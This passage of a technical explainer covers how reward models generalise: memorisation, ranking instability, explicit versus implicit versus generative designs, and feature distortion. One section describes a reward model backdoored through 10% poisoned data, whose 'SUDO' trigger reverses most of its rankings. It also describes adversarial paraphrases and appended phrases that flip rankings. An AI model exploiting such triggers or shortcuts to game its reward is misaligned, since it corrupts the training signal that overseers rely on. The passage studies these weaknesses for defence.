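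If the tester doesn't know which surface features to vary, an automatic search can suggest some. *UNMASK* (2026) ran one on RewardBench 2 and found that length, the number of list items and formatting markers predicted the preferred answer in several areas. In precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that the area had no surface cues or that the search could not express them. The search didn't use a reward model, so it identified features that a model could exploit, and the tester would still need ties to find out whether a particular model does.

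### Counterfactual memorisation

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which preference pairs a reward model gets right only if it trained on them. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation (CM), is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big],$$

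where $P(y^+ \succ y^-)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. If models that trained on a pair give that choice an average probability of 0.9 and models that didn't give it 0.4, the pair's CM is 0.5. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.85 has a CM of only 0.05, because the model could mostly work out the ranking from other pairs.

For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Each pair was left out of 5 of the subsets. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so a held-out pair always came from a user the model had not seen in training. This tests generalisation to new users within the same dataset, but not to unseen combinations of patterns, because they did not withhold any combination.

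The datasets differ in ways that matter for the results. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, who rated answers from 1 to 100. Its opening answers came from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, who picked the best of four answers, all written by one model.

To find out what distinguished the pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' own information about users and answers. They then trained a small network to predict the two averages and the CM of each pair from the differences between its answers. In PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variance for trained pairs, 52% for held-out pairs and 39% for CM, compared with 63%, 38% and 33% in Community Alignment. They used SHAP, an attribution method, to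 estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

The reward models memorised easy pairs most. When a PRISM user had rated two answers very differently, models trained on that pair ranked it with more confidence, but the confidence of models that had not seen it barely rose unless the difference was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good model would learn the obvious cases as general rules and memorise the difficult ones. However, their training loss for PRISM may have caused part of the memorisation of easy pairs, because it included the difference in ratings to widen the score gap for clear preferences. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, but the strength of the preference, estimated from different users' choices on the same prompt, was still the best predictor for trained pairs.

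They also found traces of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names but could identify them by style, and they favoured roughly the same ones as the users did. When an answer from a usually preferred language model lost, the reward models did moderately worse on trained pairs and much worse on held-out ones. In Community Alignment, the reward models had trouble with held-out pairs from users who had at most finished secondary school. These users had similar topics and command of English to the rest, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave.

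On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on simple rules, favouring longer answers and answers that comply with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as pairs where the preferred answer was a refusal or a single word. The invented choice between a polite refusal and a curt compliant answer therefore has a close counterpart in real data. Reward models trained on these two datasets would tend to score the curt answer higher for complying but lower for being short.

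Verhoeven and colleagues got all of these results from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A partial repeat with a 3B model gave strongly correlated results. They trained for three passes over the data instead of the usual one to study memorisation, which lowered held-out accuracy slightly, to 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. With only five models per held-out pair, the estimates for single pairs are noisy. The attributions are also correlations, so they don't prove that a model used length or a writer's style to reach its score.

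### Small edits that reverse a ranking

Editing the text can show more directly what a score depends on. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as a correct ranking that reverses after an edit, even though the answers keep their substance and people would still prefer the same one. It tests two kinds of edit on four reward models.

For paraphrases, they found the five tokens in each answer that most affected its score and had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the ranking reversed. For appended phrases, they added a warning to the preferred answer, for example that it might be harmful or misleading, and praise to the rejected one. They tried five such combinations. The results below are for harmlessness pairs from the data that Bai and colleagues collected. The last two columns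 count only pairs the model had ranked correctly before the edit.

| Reward model | Correct before editing | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by appended phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These are worst-case figures, because the experimenters kept editing until a ranking reversed. Ordinary rewording would presumably reverse rankings less often. The appended phrases are also arguably not harmless edits, since a reader could reasonably mark down a good answer that ends with a statement that the answer is misleading. Poisoned-Reward-7B has another weakness, which its developers planted by corrupting 10% of its training examples. Inserting the word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct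 rankings.

To trace the reversals inside the models, the experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number ideally represents one recognisable property of the text. The experimenters then trained classifiers to tell the original pairs from the edited pairs that had reversed. For paraphrases and the Skywork Llama model, a classifier using averaged hidden states was right 50.9% of the time, close to guessing, while one using the autoencoder's features was right 94.6% of the time.

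The second classifier could have succeeded by recognising GPT-4o's style rather than by detecting instability, because it compared answers reworded by GPT-4o with original ones. When Claude did the rewording instead, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

A test on Poisoned-Reward-7B gives better evidence about causes. The experimenters suppressed the 200 features that had increased most after the edits and, for comparison, 200 random features. With the "SUDO" trigger, suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of the reversed rankings, while suppressing the random ones restored 14.1%. The figures were 50.4% and 27.0% for appended phrases, and 35.4% and 34.8% for paraphrases. The selected features therefore explain most of the trigger's effect and some of the appended phrases' effect. The test gives no sign that they explain the paraphrases' effect, perhaps because rewording spreads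 small changes over many features.

### Telling the causes apart

The causes can overlap. In the example of politeness and compliance, missing coverage leaves the ranking undetermined, and the scale of the features then makes politeness a shortcut. Scoring ties is the quickest check because it requires no training. If the format barely changes the score of the bleach warning, a shortcut based on format is unlikely.

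Counterfactual memorisation (CM) cannot by itself separate label noise from missing coverage. A mislabelled pair and a rare but correct one can both have a high CM, because in each case the other pairs point to the opposite ranking. New annotators who don't see the original labels can tell the two apart. In PRISM, many pairs that had middling probabilities whether they were trained on or held out concerned controversial political topics, on which users may disagree. Noise in the test labels also makes real differences between models look smaller. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a control model that is right on 90% of pairs will appear to score 74% and a model that is right on 75% will appear to score 65%, which shrinks the gap from 15 points to 9.

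Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage useful pretrained hidden states, which is called feature distortion. Detecting it requires a comparison with the base model. The tester can train the same small classifier on each model's hidden states to detect whether an answer corrects a mistake, using only answers without numbered steps, and then test it on answers with them. If the classifier works only on the base model, fine-tuning has probably done damage. However, a classifier can fail even when the information is there. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, averaged hidden states gave results close to guessing, although the autoencoder computed more useful features from the same hidden states. The tester should therefore try more than one kind of classifier.

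| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Retrain with a few hundred pairs from the missing combination, then with the same number from combinations already present | Only pairs from the missing combination help much | Both additions help equally, or neither helps |
| Shortcut | Score ties that differ only in the suspected feature, and sort the errors by whether that feature favours the wrong answer | The feature alone moves the score, and errors cluster where it favours the wrong answer, even in familiar combinations | Ties get nearly equal scores |
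| Label noise | Have several new annotators label the failed pairs and a sample of the training pairs | They often disagree with each other or with the original labels | They agree with the original labels on the pairs the model gets wrong |
| Damaged representation | Train the same classifiers on the hidden states of the base model and the reward model, and test them on the missing combination | They work on the base model and fail on the reward model | They work on both models, or fail on both |

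## Choosing how the reward is computed

How a reward model computes its score affects which shortcuts it learns. Developers can turn one base model into three kinds of reward model and train them all on the same preference pairs. The three may fit those pairs equally well but rank reworded answers differently.

### Three ways to compute a score

An explicit reward model is the standard design, with a reward head on the hidden state at the answer's last token.

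An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio from DPO, which measures how much more likely training has made the answer:

$$r_{\text{IM}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This score is a sum with one term for each token.

A generative reward model uses the language-model head to predict a verdict. Its input may be the prompt, one answer and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is then the probability of "Yes". In the pairwise version, the input contains two answers labelled A and B, and each answer's score is the probability of its letter. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of that probability.

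The order of the two answers can affect the verdict, so *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) averages over both orders. If the bleach warning gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its score is 0.7. Some generative models also write a critique before the verdict.

### Early results on the implicit reward

In 2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared explicit and implicit reward models built from three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On test data from the same source as the training data, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

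The exceptions included Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its implicit version did about 1 point better than the explicit one on two other chat datasets. The choice of reward model also affected later training. After two more rounds of DPO on new answers labelled by the reward model, the language model's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

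### How one update changes another answer's score

These results didn't explain why the implicit model did worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a different answer, $\bar{y}$. They assumed that training changes only the reward head or the language-model head, so the hidden states stay fixed.

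For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \langle \bar{h},\ h^+ - h^- \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pressure to widen the gap, which is 0.269 at a gap of 1. The vectors $\bar{h}$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the final hidden states of the other answer, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

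In the bleach example, the warning had the hidden state $(0.5, -1.2, 2.0)$ and the half-cup answer had $(0.1, -0.4, 0.75)$, so the difference is $(0.4, -0.8, 1.25)$. Suppose the versions with numbered steps, which are missing from training, have hidden states $(0.4, -1.0, 1.6)$ for the warning and $(0.2, -0.5, 0.9)$ for the half-cup answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the prose pair raises the numbered warning's score by 0.080 and the numbered half-cup answer's score by 0.043, so the warning gains about 0.036 on the half-cup answer.

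This works because the hidden states of the numbered answers differ in roughly the same direction as those of the prose answers. If the numbered format made the two differences perpendicular, the step would not change the gap. An answer's words affect the reward only through its hidden state.

The implicit model's update compares every token of the other answer with every token of the training answers:

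$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\, \langle \bar{h}_k, h^+_l \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\, \langle \bar{h}_k, h^-_l \rangle \Big].$$

Here $\bar{h}_k$ is the hidden state just before token $k$ of the other answer, and $h^+_l$ and $h^-_l$ are the hidden states just before token $l$ of the preferred and rejected answers. The coefficient for the preferred answer is

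$$\rho_{k,l}(y^+) = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y}_k = y^+_l] - P_l(\bar{y}_k) - \bar{P}_k(y^+_l) + \sum_v \bar{P}_k(v)\, P_l(v),$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{P}_k$ and $P_l$ are the next-token probabilities at the two positions. The coefficient for the rejected answer has the same form.

Suppose the preferred answer says that bleach "damages" wool, and at that point the model gives "damages" a probability of 0.5 and "harms" 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 spread thinly over many other words. Suppose the model also gives the same probabilities at the same point in another warning. If that warning also uses "damages", the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41$. If it uses "harms", the coefficient is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.41 = -0.49$. The hidden states before the two words are similar, so this pair of positions raises the warning's score if it uses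 "damages" and lowers it if it uses "harms".

The probabilities at any position add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes others less likely, including its synonyms. Training makes the words of a rejected answer less likely, which has the opposite effect, so a paraphrase of a bad answer can become more likely. The full change is the sum of the effects across all pairs of positions, so shared words elsewhere may outweigh the effect of one synonym.

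For the generative model, Razin and colleagues analysed the version that judges one answer at a time. Its loss makes "Yes" more likely after a preferred answer and "No" more likely after a rejected one. The change in score is

$$\Delta r_{\text{G}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \approx \eta\, P(\text{Yes} \mid \bar{y})\, \big[ \gamma^+ \langle \bar{h}, h^+ \rangle + \gamma^- \langle \bar{h}, h^- \rangle \big],$$

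with hidden states from the end of the question about correctness. The verdict words are the same for every answer, so an answer's own words again matter only through its hidden state. The coefficient $\gamma^+$ is never negative, so similarity to a preferred answer raises the score. The other coefficient, $\gamma^-$, ranges from −2 to 1, so similarity to a rejected answer could occasionally raise the score too. That can't happen if the model puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No", because $\gamma^-$ then equals $-2\,P(\text{Yes} \mid y^-)\,(1 - P(\text{Yes} \mid \bar{y}))$, which is never positive.

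### Tokens absent from training

Razin and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified case. The hidden states are fixed, every answer is a single token, the learning rate is small, and both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. The test pairs contain only tokens that never occurred as answers in training.

Under these conditions, the implicit model gets exactly 50% of the test pairs right however long it trains. The language-model head has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a training pair changes only the rows of its two answer tokens. The rows of two unseen tokens therefore don't change, so both tokens get the same score.

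The explicit model can do better, depending on its hidden states. With enough training, its reward head aligns with the direction that separates the preferred and rejected training answers by the widest margin, so it correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem guarantees good results only if the base model already arranges unseen answers along the same direction as the training answers. If it doesn't, the explicit model may do no better than the implicit one.

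The theorem concerns unseen tokens, but an unseen combination usually consists of familiar ones. For example, a correction in numbered steps has the same numerals as a recipe and many of the same words as a correction in prose. Razin and colleagues also cite Im and Li (2025), who prove under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise to new prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

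### Tests with new wording

To test the prediction about paraphrases, Razin and colleagues trained models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The four preferred answers agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, as in "My response would be absolutely", the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right on only about 2% of the pairs. That is far below the 50% predicted by the theorem, which suggests that training had made the implicit models rank the wrong paraphrases higher. The generative models did as well as the explicit ones.

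This was an extreme case, with so few answers and 50 passes over the data. A more realistic experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers with preference labels from GPT-4. Razin and colleagues trained each kind of model on 2,000 pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three random seeds for each. Training changed all the weights, including those that produce the hidden states.

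For the test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in 200 other UltraFeedback pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. One of the 40 paraphrases checked manually had changed the meaning. The last three test sets, of 200 pairs each, contain mathematics or code. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test set | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
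| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

The explicit model beat the implicit one in all 18 comparisons on the original wording and all 18 on the paraphrases, by almost the same margin on both. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit model's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit model's by 3.0. The implicit model was less accurate throughout, but these figures don't show that new wording hurt it more.

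Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on the original wording to the same weakness, because even in-distribution test answers use different words from the training answers. This is plausible, but other differences between the designs could also lower accuracy on every test. They ruled out two of these differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the pattern remained when the explicit model averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens and when the implicit model's formula omitted the reference copy.

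Another experiment gives clearer evidence of a larger drop. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems, all three designs ranked 97–98% of its test pairs correctly. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8%, the generative models 91.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Implicit models trained on chat had done better on the same mathematics pairs, scoring 73.7%. Razin and colleagues class the shift from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change of wording within one domain, although two separately built datasets may differ in other ways.

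Sampling 200 test pairs gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points, so differences of 2 or 3 points in the table may be due to chance. The models also made five passes over a small training set and by the end got more than 99% of it right. A reward model trained for one pass over 100,000 pairs may depend less on exact wording.

### Conflicting results on mathematics and code

After training on chat, the implicit model did best on code and on one of the two mathematics sets. It beat the explicit model in 13 of 18 comparisons on code and 14 of 18 on RewardBench mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, it also did best on code, scoring 74.0% compared with 60.4% for the explicit model and 64.5% for the generative one. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage.

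The 2024 comparison found the opposite for one of its models, Gemma-2B, when it was trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit version scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning area (mathematics and code), and the implicit version scored 71.7%. Training on the smaller Chatbot Arena dataset reversed the order, with 62.0% for the explicit version and 73.6% for the implicit one. The 2024 study used far more of UltraFeedback than Razin and colleagues did, so the implicit model's advantage may depend on having little training data, but neither study tested this by varying the amount of data.

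### Is generating harder than verifying?

Another explanation for the implicit model's lower accuracy is that its task is harder, since on many problems finding a solution is harder than checking one. An explicit model only has to recognise a good answer, but an implicit model raises an answer's score by becoming more likely to write it.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. Multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new model that scores every correct answer exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model would do so at most about once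 in 45 million.

That bound is much weaker when $\beta$ is small. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, so a score gap of 1 gives a factor of $e^{100}$, which is too large to rule out anything in practice. A direct test is therefore more informative.

The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of 10 points, with a valid cycle as the preferred answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, as both an explicit and an implicit reward model on 1,000 such pairs.

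On 200 test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy was 0.993 and the explicit model's was 0.980, a difference of only two or three pairs. The implicit model tried each training and test prompt once and never wrote a correct cycle. It had learned to check cycles without learning to find them, so the difficulty of generating does not by itself make an implicit model inaccurate. The experiment covers one artificial task, and the difficulties of generating and checking could still interact in ordinary language. The experiment also leaves open whether DPO produces worse language models than reinforcement learning for this reason, which Razin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

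### Learning from answers without labels

The generative models in those tests learned only from labelled pairs. Wang, Gan and colleagues added an earlier stage that needs no preferences. In this stage, the model learns to write two answers to the same prompt, one after the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi_\theta([y_a, y_b] \mid x).$$

The aim is for the model to learn how answers relate to prompts and to each other before it learns which ones people prefer. It then trains on labelled pairs to predict A or B. This second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If $z$ is the language-model head's output for the correct letter minus its output for the other one, the loss is

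$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z) + \epsilon z.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the gap grows.

Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and hid the labels in the first stage. They tested the resulting model, GRAM, on other pairs from the same collection, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These are the results for models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

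| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, labelled pairs only | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The ordinary generative model was less accurate than the explicit one on familiar data but more accurate on the other two test sets. GRAM was more accurate than both models on all three. With a 3B base model, the RewardBench scores were 72.8% for the explicit model, 78.8% for the generative one and 83.6% for GRAM. Without its first stage, GRAM scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench.

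GRAM processes both answers together, while an explicit model scores each one separately, which may account for part of the difference. In the tests by Razin and colleagues, the generative model also judged one answer at a time, and it had no consistent advantage over the explicit model. The two studies also used different base models, and one had 200 times as many training pairs as the other, so comparing them doesn't show how much the second answer helps.

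In a further experiment, which comes closer to filling a gap in the preference data, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge summaries using 5,000 labelled pairs. Models trained on these pairs alone were 56.5% accurate. A first stage of training on 100,000 unlabelled pairs that excluded summaries raised accuracy to 67.4%, a general mix that included summaries to 71.6%, and summaries alone to 74.7%. Unlabelled summaries therefore helped, even though they contained no information about what people preferred. This suggests that unlabelled corrections in numbered steps might help with the bleach example, but adding summaries changed both topic and format, and the second stage included labelled summaries.

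Related evidence comes from value models, which estimate during reinforcement learning how well an unfinished answer will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a generative value model with one that outputs a scalar. The generative model's error was somewhat lower on familiar mathematics problems and less than half as large on harder problems from the AIME competition.

Pairwise scoring is less convenient in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes one answer and the algorithm needs one number. Usually, the policy writes a second answer for comparison, and the probability that the first is better serves as the reward. *RRC* gives two reasons why this can be a poor reward. When the reward model writes a critique first, the probability often collapses and no longer shows how much better an answer is. The probability also reflects the model's confidence rather than the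 size of the quality gap. *RRC* instead compares several answers to the same prompt and scores each by its number of wins, which requires more calls to the reward model.

### Matching the design to the shift

For new wording or another language, the evidence favours explicit and generative models. An explicit model is simpler because it scores each answer in one pass through the network, without needing a second answer for comparison. When the topic, format and source of the answers all change, a pairwise generative model has better results, especially if the developer has plenty of unlabelled answers from the new setting. For a move from chat to mathematics or code where no program can check the answers, an implicit model is worth testing because it did better in some comparisons.

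None of these experiments withheld a combination of patterns, and the theory gives no clear prediction for one. Turning the bleach warning into numbered steps keeps most of its words, which should help an implicit model. An explicit model depends more on whether the base model represents a correction similarly in both formats. To choose between them, the tester could train each design once on the control set and once on the withheld set, then compare how much accuracy each loses on the missing combination.

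## Keeping hidden states close to the base model

Preference training changes the base model's hidden states to fit the texts in the training pairs. Even if the base model represents a correction similarly in prose and in numbered steps, training can remove that similarity when fitting the pairs doesn't require it.

### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed a theory of this damage, which they call feature distortion, and tested it on image classifiers. They compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, including those of a newly added head. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only the head.

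An invented example shows how the damage comes about. Suppose each answer to the bleach question enters the model as two numbers. The first, $x_1$, measures how clearly a prose answer corrects the mistake, and the second, $x_2$, measures the same for a numbered answer. The model combines them into one feature and multiplies it by the head's only weight, $v$:

$$h = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, \qquad r = v\,h.$$

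Pretraining set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to 1, so the feature treats both formats alike. A clear correction should score 2 in either format, but the training data contain only prose corrections, denoted $(1, 0)$.

Linear probing raises $v$ to 2, so a numbered correction, $(0, 1)$, also scores 2. Fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $b_1$ but not $b_2$, because $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. If $v$ starts at 0, training with a squared-error loss and very small steps keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ equal to 1 and stops when $v\,b_1 = 2$, which gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The prose correction correctly scores 2, but the numbered one scores only 1.25. It now ranks below a prose answer that corrects the mistake 70% as clearly, which scores 1.4.

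In this example, two numbered answers would keep their order relative to each other. A real reward head has thousands of weights, whose proportions can be wrong for unfamiliar answers, so it can also rank two unfamiliar answers in the wrong order.

### Training the head first

The head's starting weights determine how training changes the layers below. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient pushes the preferred answer's hidden state in the direction $g\,w$ and the rejected answer's in the direction $-g\,w$, where $w$ is the head's weights and $g$ is how strongly the loss pushes to widen the gap between their scores. A new head has random weights, so the direction of the first pushes is unrelated to quality. The score gaps also start near 0, so $g$ is initially about 0.5 on every pair.

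Starting the head with very small weights only delays the harm. The push on the hidden states is weak at first, but it strengthens as the head's weights grow, while $g$ is still large on most pairs. In the example above, the head's weights started at 0 and training still distorted the feature.

If $v$ starts at 2 instead, the error on the training data is already 0 and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Even with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random head leaves some error on inputs that the training data don't cover, however early or late training stops. The minimum error in their theorem grows with

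$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ is the ideal one. If linear probing has already found the ideal head, fine-tuning from there leaves no error.

In the experiments, models were trained on six image datasets and tested on ten others that differed from the training data. In one case, the training images showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracies.

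| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets, and the other two closely resembled the training data. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't close the gap, even when Kumar and colleagues used out-of-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop. Fine-tuning then reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

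On the dataset with the bears, they found that fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Training the head first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. In the invented example, the feature for unfamiliar answers did not move at all, but here plain fine-tuning moved the features for unfamiliar images 89% as far as those for familiar ones. Real distortion therefore differs much less between familiar and unfamiliar inputs than the simple theory suggests.

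Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to Transformers that classify text. They approximate the change in the features as proportional to the prediction errors at the start of fine-tuning, and training the head first makes these errors smaller. They also found that training the head alone makes its weights much larger, which further reduces the change in the features. With the reward head $(1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.8)$, whose length is 1.37, the hidden state must move by at least 0.73 to raise the score by 1. Doubling the weights reduces this distance to 0.36. Larger weights can also make the predicted probabilities overconfident. Dividing all the scores by a constant corrects this without changing any ranking.

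To apply the method to a reward model, a developer would freeze the base model, fit the reward head to the preference pairs, then train the whole network at a lower learning rate. This helps keep the hidden states close to the base model's, but it doesn't determine rankings that the training pairs leave undetermined, such as whether a polite refusal should score higher than a curt answer that complies.

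### Frozen and trained reward models

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested for the same damage in reward models. They trained one model with a frozen base and a small nonlinear head, and compared it with an ordinary reward model, whose hidden states could change. The table gives the accuracy of both on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training pairs, and on two other datasets.

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
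|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

With 8,000 pairs, the trained model was 3.9 points more accurate on familiar data but 3.7 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. Feature distortion would produce this pattern, but the pattern appeared on only one of the two out-of-distribution sets, and both sets differ from the training data in prompts, answers and labels at once.

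With 40,000 pairs or more, the trained model did better than the frozen one on every test. The frozen model hardly improved with more data, so the base model's hidden states were not enough for the task. Freezing may help a developer who has a few thousand pairs, but one with more data needs a method that lets the hidden states adapt without moving too far. Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss is one such method.

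### Weights, hidden states and outputs

A reward model can stay close to its base model in its weights, its hidden states, or the next-token probabilities it would give through the language-model head. Closeness in one does not guarantee closeness in the others.

A small change in a weight can have a large effect, depending on the input it multiplies. If the input is 50, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the result by 5, but if the input is always 0, the same change does nothing.

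Hidden states can also change without affecting the outputs. Suppose training swapped the first two entries of every hidden state and swapped the matching weights in the language-model head. Next-token probabilities would stay the same. But the bleach warning's hidden state would change from $(0.5, -1.2, 2.0)$ to $(-1.2, 0.5, 2.0)$, and the old reward head would score it 0.65 instead of 1.5. Conversely, a small change in the hidden state can change the most likely next word if two words were almost tied.

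LoRA limits the form of the change to the weights but not its size. What it adds to each original weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 weights. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the base model. Removing $BA$ later restores the base model.

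The formula does not limit the size of $BA$, and even a rank of 1 can shift the hidden state of nearly every text. Tomihari and Sato argue that LoRA approximates full fine-tuning in a linear model. Yang and colleagues list LoRA with a rank of 32 as the training method for their main experiments, so the comparison between frozen and trained reward models is also consistent with distortion under LoRA.

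### ANCHOR

Le and colleagues introduced a penalty on movement in the hidden states themselves, called ANCHOR, in May 2026. During training, a frozen copy of the base model processes the same texts as the reward model. At layer $\ell$ and token $t$, let $\Delta_t^\ell$ be the reward model's hidden state minus the frozen copy's. The distance for one answer is

$$D^\ell(x,y) = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, \lVert \Delta_t^\ell \rVert^2}{d \sum_t m_t},$$

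where $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for the answer's tokens and 0 for the prompt and padding, so the penalty applies only to the answer.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the hidden states have three entries. Training has moved the first token's hidden state by $(0.1, -0.2, 0.2)$ and the second's by $(0.3, 0, -0.3)$. The squared lengths are 0.09 and 0.18, and dividing their sum by $3 \times 2$ gives a distance of 0.045. If the other answer in the pair has a distance of 0.015, the anchoring loss is 0.06. The full loss for the pair is

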